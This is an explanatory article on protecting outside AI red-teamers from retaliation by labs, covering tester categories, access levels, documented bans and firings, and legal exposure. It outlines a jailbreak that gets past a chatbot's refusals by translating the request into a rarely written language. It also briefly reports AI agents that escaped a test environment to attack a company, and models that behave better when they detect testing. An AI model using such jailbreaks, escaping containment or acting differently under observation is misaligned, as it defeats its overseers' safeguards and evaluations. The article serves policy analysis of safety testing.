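# Protecting independent AI red-teamers from retaliation by the labs whose models they test

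## Outside testers and what they need from the lab

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave to find its flaws. Labs, the companies that develop and offer advanced AI models, do a lot of this testing themselves, but outside testers have found serious flaws that the labs missed. Most outside testers need something the lab controls, such as an account, a contract or early access to a model, and the lab can usually take it away. Retaliation is when a lab harms a tester, or someone who helps a tester, because of good-faith testing or its results. Proposals for preventing it range from promises not to sue to independent funding and whistleblower law, and they protect some testers much better than others.

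The term "red team" comes from security work, where it means a group with permission to imitate an attacker. AI researchers use it more loosely. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, apply it to outsiders who test released systems with or without the developer's consent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a narrower working definition of red teaming as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration. That definition doesn't fit people who test without asking well, and much of the worry about retaliation concerns them. Red teaming is the adversarial part of evaluation, which covers any systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do.

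### A researcher makes a chatbot break its rules

Suppose a graduate student pays for an ordinary account with a popular chatbot. She asks it how to forge a prescription, and it refuses, as the lab trained it to. She translates the request into a language that few people write online, and this time it answers in full. She has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past the restrictions its developer put on it. (The example is invented, but outside researchers really have found weaknesses of this kind in less widely written languages.)

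She has also broken a contract. The lab's usage policy generally forbids prompting for a range of undesirable outputs, including some that are legal. Under the terms of service she accepted when she opened the account, any breach of the usage policy is a breach of contract. The lab can close her account or sue her. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed company policies in early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others prohibited many of the techniques behind published safety research. The terms also let developers close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

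The student meant to help, but in the lab's logs she appears as a customer extracting instructions for forgery, much as a forger would. Her purpose and care set her apart. In 2022 the US Department of Justice defined good-faith security research in roughly those terms, as testing done solely to find or fix a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend that definition beyond security to any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy normally disallows.

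If the lab had instead given her a model before its release, she would have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing confidential information. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such agreements. They define OpenAI's confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and anything the tester creates or discovers by using those models, and they require OpenAI's written approval before publication. Under those terms, the student would need the lab's consent to publish her own transcript.

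### Four kinds of outside tester

The student is an *unaffiliated researcher*, meaning she uses public access and has no agreement with the lab beyond its terms of service. This is probably the most common position. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

An *invited tester* enters a bounty, access or pre-release programme on the lab's conditions. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) announced rewards for several kinds of flaw, including attacks in which planted text hijacks another user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, so the student's discovery would probably earn her nothing in this public programme. OpenAI occasionally runs private jailbreak campaigns on particular harms,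 such as biological risk, but researchers have to apply. Getting in can also depend on personal connections. Longpre and colleagues (2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that contacts at OpenAI improved access to its programmes, and said that applicants without connections might never hear back.

A *contracted evaluator* is an organisation that tests a model under a negotiated agreement, paid or unpaid. METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research have both done this for several labs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access: black-box (send queries and read the answers), grey-box (also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words) and white-box (full access to the model's internal workings, including the ability to retrain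 it). Evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Embedded evaluators* are contracted evaluators whose staff work inside the lab with access close to an employee's. The arrangement is very new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it for a METR team in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the lab supplies the six staff with equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November with four organisations. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week stay.

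Some of these arrangements give assessors less access than "close to an employee's" suggests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the founder of another safety group, who says none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the lab has not approved in advance. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

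The table sets out what the lab holds over each kind of tester. Lab employees are there for contrast.

| | Account | Depth of access | Money | Information | Legal permission | Future work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaffiliated researcher** | An ordinary account, which the lab can close | What any customer gets | Usually none from the lab; the researcher pays for use | What the lab publishes | Terms of service, which often forbid the test | Places on access programmes; jobs at the lab |
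| **Invited tester** | Ordinary or special account under programme rules | Whatever the programme opens up | Bounties or free credits | Scope and rules of the programme | Covers in-scope tests only | The next invitation |
| **Contracted evaluator** | Credentials for one engagement | Black-box to white-box, for as long as the lab agrees | Fees or credits, which some evaluators decline | Confidential material under a non-disclosure agreement | The contract, often with approval before publication | The next engagement |
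| **Embedded evaluator** | Logins to internal systems | Internal models and records, within an agreed scope | Any fee, plus equipment and a desk | Internal documents and talks with staff | The contract, often with a right to redact | Renewal of the placement |
| **Lab employee** | Staff logins | Whatever the job calls for | Salary and often shares | Internal documents and everyday conversation | The employment contract | Promotion, references |

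Anthropic's own criteria for independence include holding no equity in the lab and not depending on it financially or operationally. Those criteria are hard to meet for testers who work in the lab's offices. The table shows that a lab generally has more to withdraw from the testers it gives the most access, but withdrawing it would also attract more attention. If Anthropic sent METR's team home, newspapers would report it, whereas a student who loses her account may struggle to get anyone to notice.

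### Why a finding can bring pressure

The worry about retaliation rests on an argument that is easy to state:

1. A serious finding costs the lab something.
2. The lab controls something the tester needs.
3. The lab alone decides whether to withdraw it.
4. So a tester who makes a serious finding has reason to expect a cost.

Nothing in it requires the lab to be malicious, or even to have punished anyone yet.

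Findings can hurt a lab by delaying a release, exposing it to liability, attracting regulators or generating bad press. In November 2026, METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reported that some people in the field then called for new regulation of the practice. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from alarming behaviour among the risks to a lab of giving evaluators deeper access, and note that longer evaluations can interfere with release schedules.

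But labs also benefit from testers' findings, and they pay for them. In the 2024 talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre put Google's bounties for security flaws at more than $12 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessors bring specialised expertise and fresh perspectives that can reveal problems internal teams miss. For example, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, outside reviewers criticised the lab's method for estimating the worst a malicious user could do with it, and OpenAI changed the method. Anthropic says it also wants outsiders to vouch for what it keeps private, because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work.

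Whether a finding hurts the lab depends largely on what the finding is. A specific bug that is reported privately and fixed within a week is almost entirely a benefit. OpenAI considers paying for flaws outside its bounty programme's listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which fairly describes the findings a lab should be happy to buy. But a lab cannot quietly patch a published conclusion that a safeguard does not work or that a model should not have shipped, and the people most likely to produce such a conclusion have the most at stake in their relationship with the lab.

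### Hosted and downloadable models

The lab controls something the tester needs when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the lab's own computers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. This is much less true of a downloadable model. The lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The student could attack her copy as much as she liked without risking an account. She would also have white-box access, which few contracted evaluators get to a hosted model. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because nobody could terminate their accounts for testing at home.

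A licence can still give the lab some power over testers. Llama 2's licence provided for ending access if someone used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Even so, if all models were downloadable, most of the dependence shown in the table would disappear for unaffiliated researchers.

Not all models can be downloaded, and testing those that can does not settle much about the others. A hosted chatbot may have a filter that screens the user's message and an interface that cuts off certain answers, in addition to the model's own training to refuse, and an outsider often cannot tell which of these stopped a request. The filter and interface do not come with downloadable weights. A tester who finds a jailbreak on Llama can only learn whether it works on ChatGPT by trying it there, which makes her subject to ChatGPT's terms of service. Researchers also have good reason to prefer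 testing deployed systems with millions of users, because a flaw there puts people at risk now.

Outside testers can still depend on the lab even when they have a model's weights. To estimate the worst case for gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to be dangerous. OpenAI said that doing this at the scale it used required infrastructure and expertise uncommon outside the major labs, so it asked outsiders to review its method and results rather than repeat the work. The reviewers therefore relied on OpenAI for the evidence, even though anyone could download the model.

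Some questions are about how a model was developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. In a separate piece from May, Apollo Research (2026) adds that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, and concludes that evaluators need white-box access. Apollo is an evaluator asking for more access, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument looks right to me, because no amount of work on a public download would reveal what happened during another model's training.

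### Discretion and expectation

In early 2024, the claim that the lab alone decides was almost literally true for unaffiliated researchers. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process at three of them (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). Meta and Anthropic promised not to pursue good-faith security researchers, but both kept the "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

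Contracted evaluators can bargain, but from a weak position. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic, but it is one fairly light review, and Anthropic was free to act otherwise.

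*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its own question with a flat no, partly because the lab can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems a little too strong for the newest agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms, under which OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Labs have also publicly pledged to work with outside evaluators, and dropping them all would be embarrassing. Gyges's argument is stronger for future engagements than for one already under way, because a contract that protects an evaluator for four months does not normally guarantee a fifth, and a lab can keep its pledge while choosing different evaluators.

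A lab's motive and power to retaliate are not enough to show that it is likely to do so, and this is the strongest objection a defender of the labs can raise. Open retaliation would damage a lab's reputation. About 350 researchers signed a letter in 2024 asking labs for basic protections, and a lab that punished a well-known critic could expect complaints from many of them. A sensible lab might well conclude that silencing a tester would hurt it more than the tester's finding did.

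A tester has to act before knowing whether the lab will be sensible. Suppose a student thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of losing her account, which she also needs to run the experiments for the rest of her thesis. Even that risk could be enough to make her pick a milder test. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which people give up research or publication for fear of consequences, whether or not the lab ever punishes anyone. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait for somebody else to go first, study harmless text prompts instead of more dangerous material, or share a finding only with close contacts. In a talk, Longpre added that researchers also worry about their job prospects at the labs, and said the fear was greatest among those without connections there.

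Nobody has measured how large the effect is. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection and so had reason to notice the problem. But, as they point out, the sample excludes anyone the risk had already deterred. Competition can also push people to publish. Academics told Longpre that they hurry to post their findings on Twitter before a rival does, which suggests that fear has not silenced them. The people most likely to be deterred are probably those who gain less from publicity and depend more on a single account.

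## What counts as retaliation, tested on documented cases

A lab retaliates when three conditions hold: it harms a tester or someone who helps one, the testing was in good faith, and the lab acts because of the testing, the help or the results. People rarely argue about whether the lab did harm, since a closed account or a lost job is plain to see. Most disputes are about why the lab acted.

Harm can mean closing an account, ending an engagement, suing, or sacking an employee who answered an evaluator's questions. A serious threat counts too, because it can stop the work by itself. Withholding a favour is harder to classify. Nobody is owed a place in a bounty programme, but if a lab invites back every member of last year's programme except the one who embarrassed it, that person has lost an invitation she could reasonably have expected.

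The second condition excludes someone who extracts dangerous instructions from a model and posts them the same afternoon, because that testing was not designed to avoid harm. The definition also excludes people who criticise a lab without testing anything. Punishing them may be just as bad, but a promise to leave good-faith research alone would not protect them.

A useful way to apply the third condition is to ask whether the lab would have done the same to someone who sent the same prompts but was not testing and had nothing awkward to publish. Take the student who got a chatbot to explain prescription forgery by translating her request, and suppose an automated filter closes her account an hour later. Her testing caused the closure in the most obvious sense, because without it the filter would have had nothing to catch. But the filter would have caught a real forger too, so that alone doesn't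 show retaliation. If forgers get a warning and she gets a permanent ban, the lab should explain the difference.

This comparison can mislead when a rule forbids testing itself. Longpre and colleagues note that in early 2024 Anthropic's policy disallowed "adversarial testing." A lab can enforce such a rule against everyone who breaks it and still suspend mostly researchers. It would be odd to call each suspension retaliation, since the lab is reacting to a breach and may know nothing about the findings. The fault is in the rule, which the lab should rewrite.

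### Acts that resemble retaliation

Routine enforcement is the most common action that looks like retaliation but isn't. A lab that serves hundreds of millions of people has to close accounts, mostly automatically, and some of those accounts will belong to researchers.

A lab may also enforce a valid duty of confidence. If an evaluator agrees to keep an unreleased model's design secret and then describes it in a blog post, the lab can end the contract without retaliating, even if the same post contains a damaging safety finding. For the duty to be valid, the evaluator must at least have accepted it, and it must cover the material disclosed. The lab must also enforce it evenly. If five evaluators reveal similar details and the lab drops only the one whose report was hostile, the lab is probably retaliating, even though that evaluator did breach the duty.

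Contracts also expire, and a lab might not renew one because its budget shrank or because another organisation does the work better. These decisions are the hardest for an outsider to assess, since the lab only has to wait for the end date and choose someone else.

Retaliation and chilling effects can each occur without the other. Testers may hold back even when a lab has done nothing, and a tester whom a lab punishes may go on to publish more than before.

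### Proving the cause

Labs often act for more than one reason. Suppose a lab drops an evaluator that leaked a draft and whose last report embarrassed the chief executive. On a strict test, this is retaliation only if the lab would have kept the evaluator had the report been flattering. On a loose test, it is retaliation if the embarrassment played any part. Under the strict test, a lab can escape blame whenever it finds a real breach, and busy people commit small breaches all the time. Under the loose test, almost any action against a tester the lab disliked would count as retaliation. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the lab would have done the same thing, at the same time and just as severely, if the report had been flattering.

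The severity of a penalty can be retaliatory even when some penalty is justified. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. By his account, the main official reason was that he had leaked a brainstorming document by sharing it with outside researchers about six months before. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security, which reached the board. He said OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI has said that his raising concerns did not lead to his departure. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI had a rule-based reason to discipline him but an illegitimate reason for choosing dismissal.

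Few people who retaliate write down that they are doing it, so the evidence is usually indirect.

- **Timing.** A ban the morning after publication looks bad. But someone who publishes every month will find that a ban on a random day falls within a week after a publication nearly one time in four. For people who criticise a lab constantly, timing shows very little.
- **Comparable people.** This is the best evidence when anyone can get it. Did others who broke the same rule receive the same treatment? Usually only the lab knows.
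- **Stated reasons.** A reason carries weight if the lab gives it at the time, sticks to it, and makes it specific enough for someone to check. It loses weight if it changes, or if the penalty doesn't fit. When a lab says it is stopping one activity and also removes the tester's access to unrelated tools, the stated reason doesn't cover everything it did.
- **Appeals.** A lab that restores an account within days has probably made a mistake. If it refuses to, after a person has looked at the evidence of good faith, the mistake has become a decision.

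The lab holds almost all the evidence of why it banned a tester. The tester knows little beyond when the ban arrived and what the email said. This is a reason to be cautious about accusations of retaliation, and equally cautious about accepting a lab's denial when it could easily produce the records and doesn't.

### Suspended accounts

In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that short prompts could make the image generator Midjourney produce near copies of frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. They wrote that Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account to continue. Longpre and colleagues add that the suspensions came without warning or justification, that testers can quickly lose hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and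 that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. Southen co-wrote that paper, so it does not independently confirm his account.

Midjourney's first ban of Southen was probably retaliation. Midjourney can point to its terms, which forbade infringing other people's copyright, and Southen was deliberately producing images that looked like infringement. But plenty of ordinary customers were making pictures of film characters at the time, apparently without losing their accounts. Midjourney also changed its terms around then, adding suspension and legal action as penalties, which suggests it was worried about this kind of testing in particular. The later bans are less clear, because by then Southen was also returning under new accounts, and most online services ban people who do that after a ban. However, he only had to do so because of the first ban.

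The same paper reports that researchers doing public-interest work have also lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, though less often than at Midjourney. It omits most of the details to protect the people involved. That is a decent reason, but it means readers know only that someone lost an account and that people who know the field vouch for the research. They can't tell whether the lab knew or cared what the research was about.

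Chance could explain many of these cases. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policy as often lax. Suppose 300 researchers break a lab's rules while testing, and a filter catches one in a hundred of their accounts more or less at random, without anyone at the lab making a decision about any of the researchers. Three researchers lose their accounts. Each knows dozens of colleagues who did the same thing and kept theirs, so each could reasonably suspect that the lab had singled them out.

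In autumn 2026, OpenAI suspended accounts over reverse engineering, or probing a product to work out how it functions. An OpenAI engineer called the suspensions mostly accidental. An accidental suspension is not retaliation, because the lab did not act on account of anyone's research, but it can harm a researcher with a deadline just as much as a deliberate one. "Mostly" also implies that some suspensions were deliberate. Those may or may not have been ordinary enforcement against people trying to copy the product, and one engineer's general remark does not show why any particular account was suspended.

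The best-documented suspension of this kind comes from social media rather than an AI lab. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory at New York University, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing them. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop and to delete their data. They refused, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts.

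Facebook said the extension scraped data without permission, including data about people who had never installed it. Those people turned out to be advertisers. Facebook also said it was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Two days later, an official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it respected users' privacy. Edelson has said the suspension came hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

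The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because Facebook had made the same objection ten months earlier, before anyone could have studied January 6. The mismatch between Facebook's reason and its penalty is stronger evidence. Facebook objected to the extension, but it also cut off the researchers' access to its library of political advertisements and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread. Neither had anything to do with the extension. Facebook's lawyers probably were sincerely worried about scraping after earlier privacy scandals, but it is hard to believe the company would have acted as forcefully against equally intrusive software if the results had been flattering. Longpre and colleagues treat the history of social media research as a warning for AI, and point out that AI labs have even more control, because their most important products require an account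 and other people can't see the outputs.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for a state AI safety law at the time. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group, described a similarly broad demand for records of whom his organisation had talked to about the restructuring.

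Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating with such groups. That is a legitimate question about an organisation that has joined a case, but it does not obviously explain a request for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

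None of this is retaliation against testers, because the nonprofits were campaigning, not testing models. The subpoenas burdened groups with a handful of staff, and they may well have been retaliation in the ordinary sense. They matter to testers mainly as evidence of how OpenAI behaves under pressure. An evaluator who reads that OpenAI asked a critic for private messages will think about what is in its own messages, and a former employee who talks to evaluators has a more direct reason to worry.

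### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. This is the most important case so far for anyone who tests models from inside a lab, because it concerns the employees an evaluator has to talk to.

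In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a testing environment, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a third researcher on contract spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

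Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that close communication with METR was essential to building trust. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its internal policies "in real time", but Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. The three also deny a separate suspicion that they were the source for The Information's 1 September report that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. They say they had no motive, because the article undermined their own efforts to get several labs to agree on limits.

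Korbak gave the most direct account of OpenAI's reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

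The reasons for Balesni's dismissal are the least clear. He was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, meaning people can still read a model's written reasoning and spot when it is planning something bad. Korbak and colleagues say he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also mention rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

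OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company described "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo attributed to a research leader praised the researchers' contributions to safety.

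OpenAI left out nearly everything that would let an outsider judge. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken, how the dismissals came about, or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. OpenAI also hasn't publicly linked the firings to METR, as Forlini notes, so the link rests on Korbak's account of a conversation. OpenAI may have good reasons for not saying more, since employers seldom discuss dismissals in detail and a company can't easily describe a leaked secret without revealing more of it. But it could let someone independent review the file, and no report suggests that it has.

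All three lost their jobs, so the first condition holds. The second condition clearly holds for Korbak, who was helping an outside investigation, as OpenAI had instructed. It may hold for Balesni, depending on how much of the complaint concerned METR and how much concerned his dealings with other companies. For Wang, no public evidence links her dismissal to helping a tester, unless the email incident was a pretext. Only her version is public, but if it is complete, dismissal was a surprisingly harsh response to an accident that she reported herself.

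The claim that OpenAI punished the three employees for speaking out is weaker than it first appears. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) notes that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in recent weeks, so a dismissal on any date in that period would have closely followed a post. Many of their coworkers spoke out too. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing AI development, and there are no reports of a mass sacking. OpenAI may have picked the three most visible employees as a warning to the others, but that is speculation, and a company sending such a warning would have little reason to praise their willingness to speak up.

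Korbak's claim about METR is harder to dismiss because, by his account, OpenAI gave his communication with an evaluator as the reason for firing him. But "the way" he communicated could mean two things. He might have given METR material that its agreement did not cover, or used a channel that OpenAI had told him not to use. That would be a breach of confidence, and firing him for it might be harsh but would not be retaliation. Or he might have followed the rules but been franker with METR than OpenAI liked, in which case firing him would be the most damaging kind of retaliation.

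OpenAI says the policies were clear, while the researchers say OpenAI was still writing them. A dated copy of the policy would do much to resolve this factual disagreement, as would Korbak's messages to METR and a record of how OpenAI treated other staff who talked to outside groups. METR was in OpenAI's offices to see confidential material, so the fact that Korbak shared some is not, alone, evidence of misconduct.

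Some of OpenAI's conduct counts against the idea that it wanted to punish METR. METR said in its August report that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR and three other organisations. This is decent evidence of how OpenAI treats evaluators, but weaker evidence of how it treats the staff who help them. OpenAI had publicly promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access, so it could not abandon METR quietly, but it had made no comparable promise about Korbak.

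A third explanation, which has had less attention, is that the firings came out of a leak investigation. The Information's article appeared a month earlier, and companies usually look for the source of a leak. Investigators who search people's messages for one thing often find others. OpenAI could have wrongly suspected the three researchers of the leak, found lesser breaches in their messages, and dismissed them for those. That would fit both OpenAI's talk of a "pattern" and the researchers' insistence that they leaked nothing. It would be a poor way to treat them, but it wouldn't be retaliation for helping METR. Nobody has confirmed this version either. On the public evidence, Korbak has a serious but unproved claim, and OpenAI could probably settle the matter by showing a neutral reviewer a few documents.

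### Evaluators need staff who talk freely

The damage to evaluation begins before anyone rules on whether retaliation occurred. An embedded evaluator can read logs and run models, but has to learn from staff which of ten thousand transcripts is the strange one, or that the team tried a safeguard in May and gave up on it. The Decoder reports that METR has said investigators of serious incidents need to be able to interview staff and to have access to the models involved and complete transcripts of what those models did.

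Suppose an evaluator asks an OpenAI engineer whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. Nothing happens to her if she gives a short, guarded answer. Saying what she knows would help the evaluator but might break a rule she hasn't seen. Before October she might have assumed that answering frankly was part of the job. Now she knows of a colleague who says he lost his job for the way he did that, and she doesn't know what he did wrong, so she refers the question to the legal department.

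The evaluator will probably never find out that an employee held back. Someone may notice a missing document, but a cautious answer looks much like an honest one from a person who knows little. The evaluator's report can then lack important information even if the lab redacted and vetoed nothing. A contract that protects METR from pressure doesn't prevent this, because the pressure is on the employee. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and according to the internal memo, OpenAI agrees with their recommendations.

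Clear rules would help, even fairly strict ones. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to unapproved staff, which restricts the evaluator but at least lets staff on the approved list know that they are allowed to talk. The drawback is that OpenAI chooses the list. An evaluator looking for something the company would rather not discuss will want to talk to people who aren't on it, and those people have the least protection. Whether the law would protect them depends heavily on what they report and to whom.

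### How much research fear prevents

The three researchers wrote that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They had friends inside the company, so they were well placed to hear about it. But they had also just lost their jobs, wanted OpenAI to change course, and were describing the feelings of people they no longer worked with. No survey of OpenAI's staff has tested the claim. It is still plausible, and more so because OpenAI was vague about the reason for the firing. When a lab cites only a breach of trust, rather than a specific act such as copying model weights, cautious employees will avoid anything that might have been the breach, which in this case includes talking to METR.

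For outside testers, most of the evidence is still the informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues drew on. That sample misses people who have already been deterred, which makes the problem look smaller than it is, and relies on campaigners, which makes it look bigger. Since there is no way to tell which bias is larger, the discussions can't establish the size of the deterrent effect, but they do support the claim that it exists and changes how people work as well as whether they work. Some of this caution comes from confusion, because testers disagree about whether to warn a lab before publishing and labs differ in how likely they are to reply. A researcher who holds back because she can't tell what is responsible isn't exactly afraid of retaliation, but the same research is lost.

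There is no systematic count of AI researchers who have lost accounts over testing or abandoned a project for fear of it. In ordinary software security, 60% of researchers in a survey that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2016 cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. That figure should not be applied to AI, because the respondents were volunteers describing what they might do, and they were worried about lawsuits, whereas AI testers mostly seem to worry about losing accounts. Some respondents may also have published flaws without telling the vendor, rather than keeping quiet.

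A useful survey of AI testers would have to reach people who considered testing a hosted model and didn't, including those who switched to downloadable models or left the field. Its questions would need to be about particular projects, because almost anyone asked about fear in general will report some. It would also have to separate fear of the lab from other reasons for dropping a project, such as cost or an uninterested supervisor.

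Labs could supply part of the answer without a survey. They know how many accounts they suspend, how many of the owners appeal as researchers, and how many of those researchers get their accounts back. If nearly all of them are reinstated within a week, the fear is mostly misplaced, and publishing the figures would be an easy way to reduce it.

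## Legal claims a lab can bring against an outside tester

A lab can sue a tester as well as close her account, and some of the laws it might use carry prison sentences. Suppose the student who got a chatbot to explain prescription forgery publishes her finding that the model refuses certain dangerous requests in English but answers them in several less widely written languages. She leaves out the forgery instructions and her exact prompts. She paid for her account, the model ran on the lab's computers throughout, and she never saw anyone else's data.

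Breach of contract is the only claim that fits her case well, and the lab would probably recover very little money from it. Most of the other claims fail on these facts, though some would become viable if the facts were slightly different. The table separates civil claims, which the lab brings itself, from criminal charges, which in the US only a public prosecutor can bring.

| Legal route | Can the lab sue? | Can the state prosecute? | What they must prove |
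|---|---|---|---|
| **Terms of service** | Yes | No | She accepted a term, broke it and caused a loss |
| **Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** | Yes, usually only for losses of $5,000 or more in a year | Yes | She entered a computer, or part of one, without authorization |
| **Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act** | Yes | Yes, if she acted wilfully and for financial gain | She got around a technical lock on a copyrighted work |
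| **Trade secrets** | Yes | Yes, though rarely | She took a real secret improperly, or revealed one she had a duty to keep |
| **Non-disclosure agreement** | Yes, if she signed one | No | She revealed material that the agreement covers |
| **Defamation** | Yes | Hardly ever in the US | She published a damaging false statement and was at fault |

### Breach of contract

The student broke her contract with the lab as soon as she sent the forgery request. Her good intentions are no defence, because liability for breaking a contract doesn't usually depend on motive.

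The lab would struggle to show a loss. The tester's queries used a few cents' worth of computing, which she paid for. The lab could claim for the hours its engineers spent on a fix, but they were repairing a flaw that the lab needed to know about anyway. The publicity hurts the lab most, but a US court is unlikely to compensate it for true statements merely because the speaker broke a contract while gathering the facts.

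An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, might be worth more to the lab than damages. A judge could plausibly order the student to stop using the service, but an order to stop publishing would face serious First Amendment objections. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 also voids standard-form terms that stop customers from publishing assessments of a product. The Act would help the student defend her write-up, though it wouldn't excuse the prompts she sent.

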